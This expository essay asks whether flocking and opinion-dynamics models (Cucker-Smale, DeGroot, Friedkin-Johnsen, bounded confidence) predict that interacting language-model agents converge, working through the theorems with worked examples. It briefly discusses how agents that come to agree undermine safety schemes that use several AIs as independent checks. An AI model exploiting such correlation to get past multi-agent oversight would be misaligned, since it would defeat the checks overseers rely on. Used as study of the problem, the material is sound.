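# Do Cucker-Smale consensus dynamics predict that interacting AI agents converge, and when is convergence a safety concern?

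## The Cucker-Smale model and the question it raises about AI agents

The Cucker-Smale model is a mathematical account of how a group without a leader, such as a flock of birds, can come to move together. Felipe Cucker and Steve Smale set it out in *Emergent Behavior in Flocks* (2007). Each bird in the model keeps adjusting its velocity towards those of the others, and under certain conditions all the birds end up flying in the same direction at the same speed.

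Programs built on large language models now read and answer one another in groups, but it is uncertain whether the Cucker-Smale convergence result carries over to them. Cucker and Smale wrote down the rule that each bird in their model follows. A language model's way of responding to what it reads came from training, and researchers can only infer it from behaviour. The question matters partly because some safety proposals use several AI agents as independent checks. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* that a group whose members have come to think alike amounts to a single check, however many members it has.

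### The model in words

Each bird in the model has a position and a velocity (its speed and direction). At each step, it adds to its velocity a weighted sum of the differences between the other birds' velocities and its own. The weight between two birds, called the communication weight, shrinks as the distance between them grows, so nearer birds have more influence. The birds then move at their new velocities, which changes the distances between them and therefore the weights for the next step.

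Two birds fly along a line, one at 10 metres per second and the other behind it at 6. With a weight of a quarter, the faster bird slows to 9 and the slower one speeds up to 7, which halves the gap between their speeds. But the leader is still pulling away, and the birds affect each other less as the distance between them grows. If influence fades slowly enough with distance, their velocities always converge, but if it fades faster, convergence can depend on how far apart the birds started and how different their initial velocities were.

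In this literature, flocking means that all velocities approach a common value while the distances between the birds stay bounded. Consensus is a broader term that requires only that some quantity every agent has approaches a common value.

In an older model by the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues, each bird takes the average heading of only the birds within a fixed radius. Birds can then lose touch entirely, so proofs of convergence had to assume something about which birds see each other at every future moment. In the Cucker-Smale model, influence weakens with distance but never reaches zero, and the conditions for convergence concern only the starting positions and velocities. The model therefore looks useful for predicting whether a group will flock from how it starts out. However, it assumes that every bird influences every other at all times, which Cucker and Smale call an idealisation.

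The Cucker-Smale model may have begun as a model of language evolution. Choi and Haskovec (2018) say that it did in *Cucker-Smale Model with Normalized Communication Weights and Time Delay*, and that the flocking interpretation took over later. The 2007 paper opens with birds, but it also gives the emergence of a common language, and of a common belief in a price system, as examples of the same process, and its last section is about language. In that section, each agent has a position and a language. Agents move towards others whose languages resemble theirs, because they communicate better with them, and each agent's language changes under the influence of agents nearby. Cucker and Smale interpret convergence of positions as the formation of a tribe, and convergence of languages as the emergence of a common language. They assume that influence is mutual, which suits a population with no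 leaders.

Researchers have since applied the model well beyond both subjects. *On the Mathematics of Swarming* (Tadmor, 2021) gives bacteria, pedestrians, opinions, markets and drones as examples of where this kind of alignment occurs. *The Mathematical Theory of Behavioural Swarms* (Fabregas, Liao and Outada, 2025) reviews versions with a hierarchy of leaders and versions in which traders herd in financial markets.

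### What a language-model agent is

An AI agent is a running copy of a model with its own instructions and context. The model's weights are numbers set by training and are unrelated to the communication weights in the Cucker-Smale model. They are the same in every copy and do not change in ordinary use. The instructions give the copy a role or a job. The context is all the text available to the copy at a given moment: its instructions, the conversation so far, documents it has opened, and anything other agents have written to it. The model produces a reply from that text, and usually the other agents see only the reply.

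Fadel and colleagues built groups of 25 agents, each group from copies of a single model. Every agent got a persona, which consisted of a role, a disposition (firm or open) and a starting opinion. From the second round on, each agent wrote a new argument with the persona, the topic, its own last argument and its neighbours' last arguments in its context. The context never included a record of the agent's current opinion, so an opinion could carry over from one round to the next only through the persona and the agent's own last argument.

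Two agents with identical weights can behave quite differently. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, an agent tasked with setting an Islamic prayer schedule answered another agent's post from an Islamic point of view. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* attributes this to the task and suggests the resulting personality may last only until the context changes.

### How agents influence one another

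The simplest channel is a message, where one agent's output goes into another agent's context. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) connected 20 agents this way. In every round, each agent received its own latest statement and those of its neighbours. The influence graph is the network that records which agents receive which other agents' output.

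Agents can also affect each other without communicating directly. For example, one agent marks a task as done or edits a shared file, and another acts on the change. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, cites earlier designs with shared ledgers and task queues, but uses a much simpler arrangement. Wang's agents have no memory and receive no messages. Each sees only its own state and the states of its neighbours, much like a bird in a flock.

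Agents can also interact on public boards such as Moltbook. Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* explains that an agent with access to the site can run one command to read posts and another to write one. *Humans welcome to observe* (2026), a measurement study of the site, covers 44,411 posts. But Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that some humans appeared to be posing as agents, which makes it hard to treat the site as a record of what agents do among themselves.

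Agents can also influence each other more slowly, through training. If a developer trains one model on another model's output, the trained model's weights change, and so do its responses in every later conversation. Something similar can happen by accident when agents' posts end up in the web text used to train later models. Unlike the influence of a message, the effects of training remain after an agent's context is cleared.

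### Translating birds into agents

To apply the model to AI agents, we can treat velocity as behaviour, such as the opinion an agent states, the answer it gives or the convention it follows. Position then represents whatever determines whose output an agent sees, such as its place in a network or the ranking in a feed. The claim is then that agents adjust their behaviour towards that of the agents whose output they see, and more strongly the closer those agents are. The closest precedent is the language section of the 2007 paper, which applies the model to changes in language instead of motion.

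The first difficulty in applying the model to AI agents is measuring their behaviour. A bird's velocity is three numbers, but an agent produces text, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts. Each study therefore has to choose how to turn text into something that can be averaged. Yazici and colleagues had a second language model score each statement from −3 (against) to 3 (for). *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) used an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and measured how much nearer each post lay to a sample text in favour than to one against. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) computed the probability that a model gives a claim from the probabilities it assigns to the digits of its answer. These measures may not always agree about when a group has converged.

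These scores also leave out a lot. Two agents with the same score on gun control may have unrelated reasons for their position and disagree on the next question. A few studies capture more detail. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) includes a task in which agents give ratings on four scales at once, and *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) treats a belief as spread over several possible answers. Even so, a finding that agents converged applies only to what the researchers chose to score.

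The analogy between birds and AI agents is weaker for position than for velocity. In the Cucker-Smale model, a bird's velocity changes its position, and position determines influence, so behaviour feeds back on influence. In the experiments of Fadel and colleagues and of Yazici and colleagues, the influence graph stays fixed for the whole run, so an agent that changes its mind keeps the same neighbours. The feedback may well exist outside the laboratory, for instance where a feed shows agents the posts most like their own. One of the rules that Probine and colleagues fitted comes close to it by letting influence fade as the gap between two opinions grows (homophily), although an agent's opinion then has to serve as its position as well. For feeds, physical distance may be the wrong measure. Tadmor describes versions of the model in which influence depends on how many others stand between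 two individuals, which better suits an agent that reads the top twenty posts.

In the Cucker-Smale model, the communication weight is a number in an equation, so it applies to a simulated bird automatically. Yazici and colleagues had to put their weights into the agents' instructions in words. They told self-confident agents to give 80% of the weight to their own previous opinion, and open-minded agents to give theirs 60%. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model then weighs what it reads in those proportions.

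We can still apply the model without knowing the exact weight. Tadmor notes that the weight's shape is not necessarily known in other applications either, and asks what whole classes of weights imply. Not knowing whether an agent moves towards its neighbours at all is a more serious problem. The convergence proofs assume that it does, but an agent might ignore what it reads or move away from it.

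In a couple of studies, velocity means the physical or simulated motion of the agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* (2025) describes simulated birds whose headings came from a language model prompted to keep them apart, aligned and together. In the first attempt, most replies were in a format the simulation could not read. After a stricter prompt, small clusters formed, but only briefly. In *Controlling Collectives of AI Agents in Reasoning Space with Spatial Transformers* (2026), robots steered by a language model learn to fly together by imitating a central controller that already has an alignment term. These are the most literal cases of flocking, but they bear least on the question here because the designers supplied the alignment rule.

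### Convergence with and without interaction

People use the word "convergence" for at least three different things that groups of AI agents do.

Agents with fixed weights can influence one another in context, which is the case most like the birds in the Cucker-Smale model. Each agent reads what the others wrote, and this changes its next reply. Clearing the contexts removes any agreement that came from this influence.

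Agents can also change each other's weights through training. This changes their response rule, whereas a Cucker-Smale bird always follows the same rule. A theorem about fixed rules does not directly apply to this case, and a similar conclusion would require some account of how the training works.

Finally, copies of one model can act alike without interacting. If a thousand copies are asked the same question, many of them will give the same answer because the same weights are processing the same text. In Cucker-Smale terms, every communication weight is zero and the velocities were equal at the start.

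All of these can produce a group that agrees. To separate influence from prior similarity, Fadel and colleagues ran each group twice, once with the agents interacting and once with each agent reading only its own earlier text. Both runs shared the same first round, so any systematic difference afterwards must come from reading the others. Without such a control, agreement among copies is not evidence that they average anything. The cause also determines the remedy, since a designer would have to change the model to address prior similarity and the way the agents communicate to address influence.

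It would be just as wrong to test one copy alone and scale up the result to a group. Flint et al. (2026) argue in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction makes a group's behaviour harder to anticipate than a single model's.

(Related mathematics also describes how tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, cluster inside a single transformer, as Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, sets out, but that is a different question from whether separate agents come to agree.)

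### Which models researchers have fitted

Nobody appears to have fitted the Cucker-Smale model to language-model agents. Most published tests use the simpler, related DeGroot model, in which each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it can see, usually including its own, and the weights never change. Yazici and colleagues compare their agents with this model, and Dhayalkar tests its assumptions separately on eight open language models. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, fit both the DeGroot model and the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which adds a pull back towards each agent's initial opinion. Yang also works from the Friedkin-Johnsen model, but measures the strength of influence directly by changing what a neighbour says and recording how far the agent shifts.

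Probine and colleagues make the broadest comparison, with eight rules built from averaging, attachment to one's first opinion, homophily, and the language model's bias towards one opinion, regardless of what its neighbours say. Their survey of earlier fits covers DeGroot, Friedkin-Johnsen and the Hegselmann-Krause model, in which agents disregard opinions too far from their own, but it does not include Cucker-Smale.

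Other researchers use spin models, which come from the physics of magnets. Each agent is in one of a few states, often two, and tends to take the state that most of its neighbours are in. *Language Understanding as a Constraint on Consensus Size in LLM Societies* (2024) has agents choose between two opinions and fits a majority force, a number for how strongly an agent follows the majority rather than picking at random. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes the comparison with a ferromagnet, whose atoms tend to line up with one another. An agent in such a model switches state or keeps its current one rather than averaging with its neighbours, because there is no halfway point between option A and option B.

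Tests of the DeGroot model can provide stronger evidence against Cucker-Smale than for it. If the birds could adjust their velocities while their distances stayed fixed, the weights would stop changing and the velocity rule would be a DeGroot model, provided that each adjustment was small enough not to overshoot. Evidence that agents do not average what they read therefore counts against both models, while evidence that they do supports only the part the models share. It would not test what Cucker and Smale added, the race between agreement and separation. Testing that requires an experiment in which an agent's behaviour changes whom it hears.

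## What the convergence theorems prove

The DeGroot model is easier to analyse than the Cucker-Smale model because its weights never change. Suppose that each of n agents has an opinion that a single number can represent. Let x(t) be the list of opinions after t rounds, and let W be a table of weights whose row i records how agent i divides its attention among all the agents, itself included. No weight is negative, and each row adds up to 1. The model is then a single line:

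x(t+1) = Wx(t)

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces the idea to the social psychologist John French, who wanted to measure a person's power over a group. In French's model, everyone gives equal weight to each opinion they hear. Morris DeGroot later allowed any weights. He intended the procedure for panels of experts who want to merge their probability estimates, even if no one on the panel knows everybody's opinion.

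### Why the gap between the extremes closes

An average can't be higher than the highest number that goes into it or lower than the lowest. So the highest opinion in the group never rises and the lowest never falls, whatever the weights are. This doesn't guarantee convergence, since it also holds for a group in which every agent ignores the others and no opinion changes. The gap between the highest and lowest opinions closes only if the agents give weight to some of the same opinions.

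Take two agents. Agent 1 gives 0.8 of its weight to itself and 0.2 to agent 2, while agent 2 gives 0.4 to agent 1 and 0.6 to itself:

W = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]]

Both agents put a weight of at least 0.4 on agent 1's opinion and at least 0.2 on agent 2's. This shared weight of 0.6 adds the same amount to both new opinions, so the new opinions can differ only through the remaining 0.4. The new gap is therefore at most 0.4 times the old one. If the agents start at 0 and 90, they move to 18 and 54, then 25.2 and 39.6, then about 28.1 and 33.8. The gap falls from 90 to 36, then 14.4, then about 5.8.

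The same argument works for any number of agents, with the least overlapping pair setting the bound. *Long Time and Large Crowd Dynamics of Cucker-Smale Models* (Tadmor, 2023) credits it to Dobrushin and applies it to flocking. Two agents overlap if they both hear a third agent, even if they don't hear each other. A pair with no overlap in one round may have some over several rounds, because opinions travel through intermediaries. If, after some number of rounds, every agent's opinion includes a share of one particular agent's starting opinion, the gap shrinks by at least a fixed proportion over every stretch of that length, so it goes to zero.

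### Which groups reach consensus

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, start with strongly connected influence graphs, in which every agent can influence every other, directly or through others. A group with such a graph reaches consensus from every starting point if and only if the graph is aperiodic, meaning that the lengths of its loops have no common factor greater than 1.

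Two agents that start at 0 and 90 and each adopt the other's opinion at every step never converge. They keep swapping values because the only loop in their graph has length 2. In a strongly connected group, one agent that gives any weight to its own opinion is enough to prevent this, because it creates a loop of length 1. A group can also converge when no agent gives weight to its own opinion. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, agent 1 splits its weight between agents 2 and 3, agent 2 copies agent 1, and agent 3 copies agent 2. This group converges because its loops have lengths 2 and 3.

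In the experiments by Fadel et al. and Yazici et al., endless swapping would be a worry only if the agents ignored their own last statements.

Consensus does not require strong connection. Proskurnikov and Tempo give the exact condition in terms of closed groups, which are sets of agents that all influence one another and that no outside agent influences. The agents reach consensus from every starting point if and only if there is exactly one closed group and it is aperiodic. If there are two closed groups, neither influences the other, so nothing makes them converge to the same value. When every agent gives itself some weight, the condition is that at least one agent's influence reaches all the others, possibly through a chain. This depends only on which weights are above zero, not on their size.

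### What the group agrees on

The agents in the worked example are heading for 30, although the mean of 0 and 90 is 45. *The Projection Method for Reaching Consensus and the Regularized Power Limit* (2011) restates DeGroot's theorem on this point: if a group reaches consensus from every start, the consensus is a fixed weighted average of the starting opinions, and there is only one set of weights that it can be. Calling those influence weights s, they satisfy

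s = sW

An agent's influence is thus the sum of its listeners' influences, each multiplied by the share of attention that listener gives the agent. For the two agents above, s₁ = 0.8s₁ + 0.4s₂, so s₁ is twice s₂. The influences are 2/3 and 1/3, and the limit is (2/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 90) = 30. Agent 1 has more influence because agent 2 gives it more attention than it gives agent 2.

This influence is a measure of centrality, or how important an agent's place in the graph is, and Google's PageRank works on a similar principle. Proskurnikov and Tempo calculate the influence of three agents in a line, each averaging equally over itself and its immediate neighbours. The middle agent has an influence of 3/7 and the outer ones have 2/7 each.

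One agent can have far more influence than the individual weights suggest. Golub and Jackson consider a star, in which a central agent exchanges opinions with many followers who don't hear each other. Suppose each follower puts only 10% of its weight on the centre's opinion, and the centre puts 10% of its weight on the opinions of all the followers combined. By their formula, the centre then has half of all the influence, however many followers there are.

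A consensus can therefore be wrong even if the agents' errors would have cancelled out in a simple average. Golub and Jackson prove that when agents start with independent, unbiased estimates of a quantity, the consensus of a growing group approaches the true value if and only if the largest influence of any single agent shrinks to zero. Fast agreement doesn't indicate accuracy. A group agrees after one round whether everyone copies one agent or everyone weights all agents equally, but the consensus is that agent's estimate in the first case and the average of all the estimates in the second.

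### How fast disagreement shrinks

The long-run speed of convergence depends on the second eigenvalue of W. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a particular pattern of opinions grows or shrinks each round. The largest is always 1 and corresponds to full agreement, which averaging doesn't change. The second-largest in absolute value corresponds to the pattern of disagreement that shrinks most slowly. In the worked example it is 0.4, so the gap falls to 0.4 of its size each round. The overlap argument gives the same number here, but in larger groups it often gives only a looser bound.

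The number of rounds in which disagreement halves is

ln 2 / (−ln |second eigenvalue|)

If the gap is multiplied by 0.4 each round, it halves in about 0.76 rounds. Halving takes about 6.6 rounds at a factor of 0.9 and 69 at 0.99. A gap of 90 falls below 1 after five rounds at 0.4 and after 43 at 0.9, so a short experiment could easily miss slow convergence.

The second eigenvalue is close to 1 when a group consists of subgroups whose members listen mostly to their own subgroup. For example, 20 agents might be split into two camps of ten, with each agent giving 95% of its weight to its own camp and 5% to the other, spread evenly within each camp. After one round, everyone within a camp has the same opinion because they have all computed the same average. But the gap between the camps shrinks by only 10% per round, so the second eigenvalue is 0.9. Someone who looked at only one camp after the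 first round would conclude that convergence was complete, even though 90% of the initial gap between the camps remained.

### When links come and go

So far the influence graph has stayed the same in every round. Luc Moreau proved a more general theorem in *Time-dependent unidirectional communication in multi-agent systems*, where links can be one-way and can appear and disappear. The graph may be disconnected at every moment, but Moreau requires that, for some fixed length of time, the links that appear during every window of that length together connect one agent to all the others. *Convergence to consensus in multiagent systems and the lengths of inter-communication intervals* (2011) sets out that the update can be any continuous rule that puts an agent's new state among the states it can see, not only a weighted average with known weights. This makes the theorem more useful for language-model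 agents, whose exact update rule nobody knows.

Agents can move towards each other in every round and still never reach consensus. Suppose two agents each move a quarter of the way towards the other in the first round, then an eighth of the way, then a sixteenth, and so on. The gap between them falls by a half, then by a quarter, then by an eighth, but it never drops below 28% of its original size because the later moves are too small to close it. Conditions for consensus therefore have to rule out influence that fades too quickly. *Consensus in Multiagent Systems under communication failure* (2024) proves consensus in continuous time under three such conditions, including a version of Moreau's.

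The Cucker-Smale model has this same difficulty built into it, since influence fades as the birds drift apart.

### The Cucker-Smale equations

There are N agents, and agent i has position xᵢ and velocity vᵢ. In continuous time,

dxᵢ/dt = vᵢ

dvᵢ/dt = (K/N) Σⱼ ψ(|xⱼ − xᵢ|)(vⱼ − vᵢ)

Here ψ(r) is the communication weight between two agents at distance r, and it never increases with distance. The constant K scales all the weights.

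Any two agents influence each other equally, since ψ depends only on the distance between them. Whatever velocity agent i gains from agent j, agent j loses to agent i. These changes cancel across the flock, so the mean velocity stays constant, as Ha and Tadmor (2008) show in *From Particle to Kinetic and Hydrodynamic Descriptions of Flocking*. If the flock converges, it must converge to the mean of its starting velocities. Every agent therefore has equal influence on the outcome, unlike in the DeGroot model, where a central agent can dominate.

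Cucker and Smale's discrete-time theorem also requires time steps small enough to prevent birds from swapping velocities forever. This swapping would happen in the earlier example if the weight between the two birds were 1 instead of a quarter, because each would adopt the other's velocity at every step, just like the two agents who copied each other. Cucker and Smale include a similar two-bird example.

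### Why velocity differences decay

Cucker and Smale's own proof is fairly intricate. *A Simple Proof of the Cucker-Smale Flocking Dynamics and Mean-Field Limit* (Ha and Liu, 2009) gives a shorter one that reduces the flock to two numbers, X and V. X is the square root of the sum of the members' squared distances from the flock's centre, so it measures how spread out the flock is. V is the same calculation for velocities relative to the mean velocity, so it measures how much the members' velocities differ. Flocking means that V goes to zero while X stays bounded.

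The flock can't spread faster than its velocity differences allow, which gives the first inequality:

|dX/dt| ≤ V

For the other inequality, take the rate of change of V². Each pair of agents contributes vᵢ·(vⱼ − vᵢ) + vⱼ·(vᵢ − vⱼ), which equals −|vⱼ − vᵢ|², so

d(V²)/dt = −(K/N) Σᵢⱼ ψ(|xⱼ − xᵢ|) |vⱼ − vᵢ|²

Every term on the right reduces V. To find out by how much, note that no two agents are more than 2X apart, so every weight is at least ψ(2X). And because the relative velocities add up to zero, the sum of |vⱼ − vᵢ|² over all i and j is exactly 2NV². Putting these together gives

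dV/dt ≤ −Kψ(2X)V

(Ha and Liu's printed version has K/N in place of K, because they drop a factor of N when they count the pairs. Ha and Tadmor have the correct count. The proof works either way, but the mistake makes large flocks look much slower to converge than they are.)

Now combine the two inequalities. Whenever X grows by a small amount, V must fall by at least Kψ(2X) times that amount. It follows that

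V(t) + K ∫ ψ(2s) ds ≤ V(0)

where the integral runs from X(0) to X(t). The flock can only spread by using up its velocity differences, and it started with a limited amount of them. Suppose the integral from X(0) all the way to infinity, multiplied by K, is larger than V(0). Then there is some size X* at which the velocity differences would run out, and the flock never grows beyond it. The weights therefore never fall below ψ(2X*), and V shrinks at least as fast as V(0)e^(−Kψ(2X*)t). This is exponential decay, the continuous-time counterpart of a fixed halving time.

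### The threshold

Everything now depends on whether the total area under the weight function is finite. Cucker and Smale use the weight

ψ(r) = (1 + r²)^(−β)

where a larger β means that influence fades faster with distance. At long range this behaves like 1/r^(2β), and the area under that curve is infinite exactly when 2β is at most 1. So for β up to 1/2, flocking is certain from any start, however fast the birds are separating. For β above 1/2 the area is finite, and the theorem applies only if the starting velocities are similar enough, given how far apart the birds are.

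The literature is confusing on this point because authors write the exponent differently. Ha and Liu write it as −β/2, which moves the threshold to 1. Choi, Ha and Li (2016), in *Emergent Dynamics of the Cucker-Smale Flocking Model and Its Variants*, list the different forms and treat them as interchangeable. In the borderline case, β = 1/2, Cucker and Smale's original proof required a condition on the agents' initial state. Ha and Tadmor removed that condition but proved only a slower kind of decay, and Ha and Liu then proved exponential decay there as well.

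Ha and Liu's starting condition becomes harder to satisfy as the flock grows, because X and V are sums over all the agents. Choi and colleagues give a version that uses only the agent farthest from the centre and the agent whose velocity is farthest from the mean. Under that version, adding agents within the same range of positions and velocities doesn't make convergence less certain.

### Two agents on a line

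With two agents on a line, the inequalities become equations and the outcome is exact. Let r be the distance between the agents and v the speed at which they are separating. Take K = 1 and the weight 1/(1 + r²), so that β is 1 and the start matters. Then dv/dt = −v/(1 + r²), and since v is the rate at which r grows, v falls by 1/(1 + r²) for each unit of extra distance. If the agents start at the same point, this means that

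v + arctan(r) = v(0)

at all times. The arctangent rises with distance but never reaches π/2, or about 1.57, so 1.57 is the most relative speed that the agents' influence can ever remove.

If the agents start with a relative speed of 1, the distance r between them grows until arctan(r) = 1, and they settle into a flock at a distance of tan(1), or about 1.56. If they start with a relative speed of 2, their influence on each other can remove at most about 1.57 of it, so they keep separating forever at a speed that approaches 2 − 1.57, or about 0.43.

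If the starting speed is exactly π/2, the relative speed goes to zero but the distance between the agents grows without limit, so they reach velocity consensus without forming a flock. Choi and colleagues prove that this happens at the borderline for a similar family of weights.

The starting distance matters as much as the speed. If two agents start 1 unit apart, the 1.57 limit on their relative speed is halved, so a pair with a relative speed of 1 no longer flocks and ends up separating at about 0.21. Stronger influence can offset a large starting distance or speed. The pair with a relative speed of 2 would flock if K were above about 1.27, although at K = 1.3 the distance between them would settle at 31 units.

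Below the threshold, convergence is certain but can be very slow. With β = 1/2 and K = 1, two agents that start at the same position with a relative speed of 10 eventually form a flock, about 11,000 units apart. By then the weight between them is about 0.00009, and their remaining relative speed takes over 7,600 time units to halve. Over a shorter period of observation, they would appear to have separated permanently.

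### Two variants closer to AI agents

In the language section of the 2007 paper, similar languages draw agents together, so they don't drift apart before they can agree. Cucker and Smale prove that both positions and languages converge from any start, however fast influence fades. Differences in position and language can only shrink, so no weight ever drops below a level set by the starting state. If a feed shows AI agents the posts most like their own, and they move towards what they read, this version seems a better guide than the flock. However, it requires every agent to have at least a little influence on every other, and a feed that shows only the top twenty posts doesn't meet that condition.

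The other variant replaces the factor 1/N. With that factor, ten agents that are close together respond to each other one-hundredth as strongly when there are 990 others far away, even though the distant agents barely influence them. Sebastien Motsch and Eitan Tadmor proposed dividing instead by the sum of the weights that an agent gives, so that distant agents barely count. This suits language-model agents better, since an agent that reads three messages presumably doesn't respond to them less because hundreds of other agents are running elsewhere. But influence is then no longer symmetric, and the mean velocity can change. The overlap argument still proves that velocities align, because it doesn't rely on symmetry. It doesn't determine which velocity they align on, and Tadmor's 2023 paper leaves that open.

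### The assumptions

These theorems share five assumptions.

1. Agents average. Each update puts an agent's new state somewhere between the states it can see, its own included. Repulsion breaks this assumption, and Tadmor's 2021 overview notes that there is still no general theory of models that combine alignment with both attraction and repulsion.

2. The influence graph or the distance between agents sets the weights. In the standard models an agent gives a neighbour the same weight whether its argument is good or bad.

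3. There is enough connection over time. At least one agent's influence has to keep reaching all the others, and it must not fade too quickly. Two stubborn agents with different opinions are enough to prevent consensus, and so is bounded confidence, where agents ignore opinions too far from their own.

4. There is no noise. Suppose the two agents who started at 0 and 90 each add an independent random error to their opinion every round, with a standard deviation of 5. The gap between them no longer goes to zero but keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 7.7. Their shared position also wanders, and after 100 rounds it will typically be some 37 points away from the predicted 30. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so some noise of this kind is likely.

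5. Nothing outside the group pulls on the agents. If each of the two agents also moves 10% of the way back to its own starting opinion every round, the gap stops shrinking at about 14. If both move 10% of the way towards the same outside value instead, say 60, they do reach consensus, but they reach it at 60 whatever their opinions were at the start.

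## When attraction does not produce a single group

In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson pointed out that nearly every model of people averaging their opinions ended in universal agreement, although real communities often stay divided. He asked "what on earth one must assume" to get a lasting split. Proskurnikov and Tempo call this the community cleavage problem. Most answers since then keep the averaging and change either whom an agent listens to or what else influences its opinion. Models with repulsion are the exception because they drop the averaging.

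### Agents that ignore distant opinions

In the Hegselmann-Krause model, each agent averages its own opinion equally with all others within a fixed distance (the confidence radius) and ignores the rest. This is called bounded confidence.

Suppose that five agents hold the opinions 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and that the radius is 0.25. The agents at 0 and 0.2 are within the radius of each other, so both move to their average, 0.1. The agents at 0.8 and 1 likewise move to 0.9. The agent at 0.5 stays where it is because its nearest neighbours are 0.3 away. After one round the opinions are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and they stop changing because the gaps of 0.4 are wider than the radius.

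Those agents never formed a single chain, but a group that starts out connected can also break up. Suppose six agents start at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 with a radius of 1, so that each one hears its nearest neighbors. The agents at the two ends hear opinions from one side only, so they move inward. After four rounds the chain is still connected, but the lowest agent is now within reach of the third, which therefore hears two agents below it and only one above. In the fifth round the third agent drops from 3.10 to 2.89, the fourth rises from 3.90 to 4.11, and they lose contact. The agents then settle into two groups of three, at about 2.67 and 4.33.

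Every agent averaged in every round, and the gap between the extremes never grew. Longer chains break up in the same way. The theorem in *The Hegselmann-Krause dynamics for equally spaced agents* (2014) implies that 600 agents spaced like this would end up as 200 groups of three.

*Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) points out that a broken link never re-forms in this model. *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) restates two other results, that the agents stop moving after a finite number of rounds and that any two remaining groups are further apart than the radius. Each remaining group is closed in the sense of the DeGroot theorem, and two closed groups are enough to rule out consensus. Unlike in the DeGroot model, where the closed groups exist from the start, the agents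 here can create them by averaging.

Hegselmann and Krause gave 625 simulated agents random opinions between 0 and 1. From the same start, a radius of 0.01 left 38 different opinions, 0.15 left two camps, and 0.25 led to consensus. They then tried 40 radii, with 50 random starts for each, and found that the typical outcome changed from two camps to one at a radius of about 0.25. The five agents above had that same radius but ended up with three opinions, because the outcome also depends on how densely the opinions fill the space between the extremes. A small group may therefore split at a radius where a large one would not.

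The language version of the Cucker-Smale model avoids these permanent splits because influence between agents never falls to zero. Over a short run, though, very weak influence would look much the same as none.

### Listening more to those who differ

Motsch and Tadmor (2013), in *Heterophilious Dynamics Enhances Consensus*, argue that when influence has a limited reach, agents agree more easily if they listen more to those within reach who think differently than to those who already think like them. They spread 100 agents' opinions evenly between 0 and 10, let each agent hear opinions up to 1 away, and varied how much opinions more than about 0.7 away counted compared with closer ones.

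The 100 agents ended up in six groups when the more distant opinions counted a tenth as much as the close ones, four groups when both counted equally, and two when the distant opinions counted twice as much. When the distant opinions counted ten times as much, all the agents agreed.

Close neighbours draw an agent at the edge of a group further in, while agents outside the group draw it back towards the rest. If the close neighbours have more weight, the group tightens quickly and loses contact with everyone else. If the distant agents have more weight, small bunches form at first (about ten bunches in the simulation), but they stay roughly 0.7 apart, which is close enough to keep influencing one another, and they eventually merge.

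Most of the evidence for this comes from simulations, and the effect doesn't always produce consensus. In a simulation of 1,000 agents with two-dimensional opinions, the ten-to-one weighting reduced the number of groups from 17 to 5. Motsch and Tadmor prove consensus only for a chain in which each agent listens to one neighbour on either side and influence doesn't weaken with distance up to a cutoff. The widest gap can't grow, because the two agents on either side of it pull each other together at least as hard as their other neighbours pull them apart, so no link breaks and the whole chain converges.

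By this reasoning, a feed that shows AI agents only the posts most like their own makes separate groups more likely.

### Agents that hold on to their first opinion

The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds an anchor to the DeGroot model:

x(t+1) = γWx(t) + (1 − γ)x(0)

A share γ of each new opinion comes from averaging, and the rest comes from the agent's own starting opinion. With γ = 1 this is the DeGroot model, and with γ = 0 every agent keeps its starting opinion. In the general version, each agent can have its own γ.

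Suppose two agents start at 0 and 100, with γ = 0.5, and each gives all of its averaging weight to the other. After one round both are at 50, and an observer who stopped there would report perfect consensus. In the next round they move apart to 25 and 75. They then move closer, to 37.5 and 62.5, and eventually settle at 33.3 and 66.7.

The final values follow from the fact that the opinions no longer change, so x₁ = 0.5x₂ and x₂ = 0.5x₁ + 50. For a group of any size with the same γ below 1, the solution is

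x(∞) = (1 − γ)(I − γW)⁻¹x(0)

where I is the identity matrix. Each final opinion is still a weighted average of the starting opinions, as in the DeGroot model. But the weights now differ from agent to agent. The first agent's final opinion is two-thirds its own start and one-third the other's, and for the second agent it is the other way round. The result also depends on W: if both agents split their averaging weight equally between themselves and each other, they settle at 25 and 75.

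A weak anchor leaves only a small disagreement. In the first version of the example, the remaining gap is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) of the original one, which is a third at γ = 0.5 and about 5% at γ = 0.9. An experimenter might reasonably count the 5% gap as agreement. But Hegselmann and Krause state that a group with enough links between its members reaches exact consensus only if all its anchored agents started with the same opinion.

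### One agent that never moves

Suppose one agent stays at 0 while all the others start at 100. Each of the others gives 5% of its weight to the immovable agent and the rest to agents like itself. Their shared opinion falls by 5% every round, so it halves in about 13.5 rounds and drops below 1 after 90. Adding more agents doesn't slow the decline as long as each still gives the immovable agent 5%.

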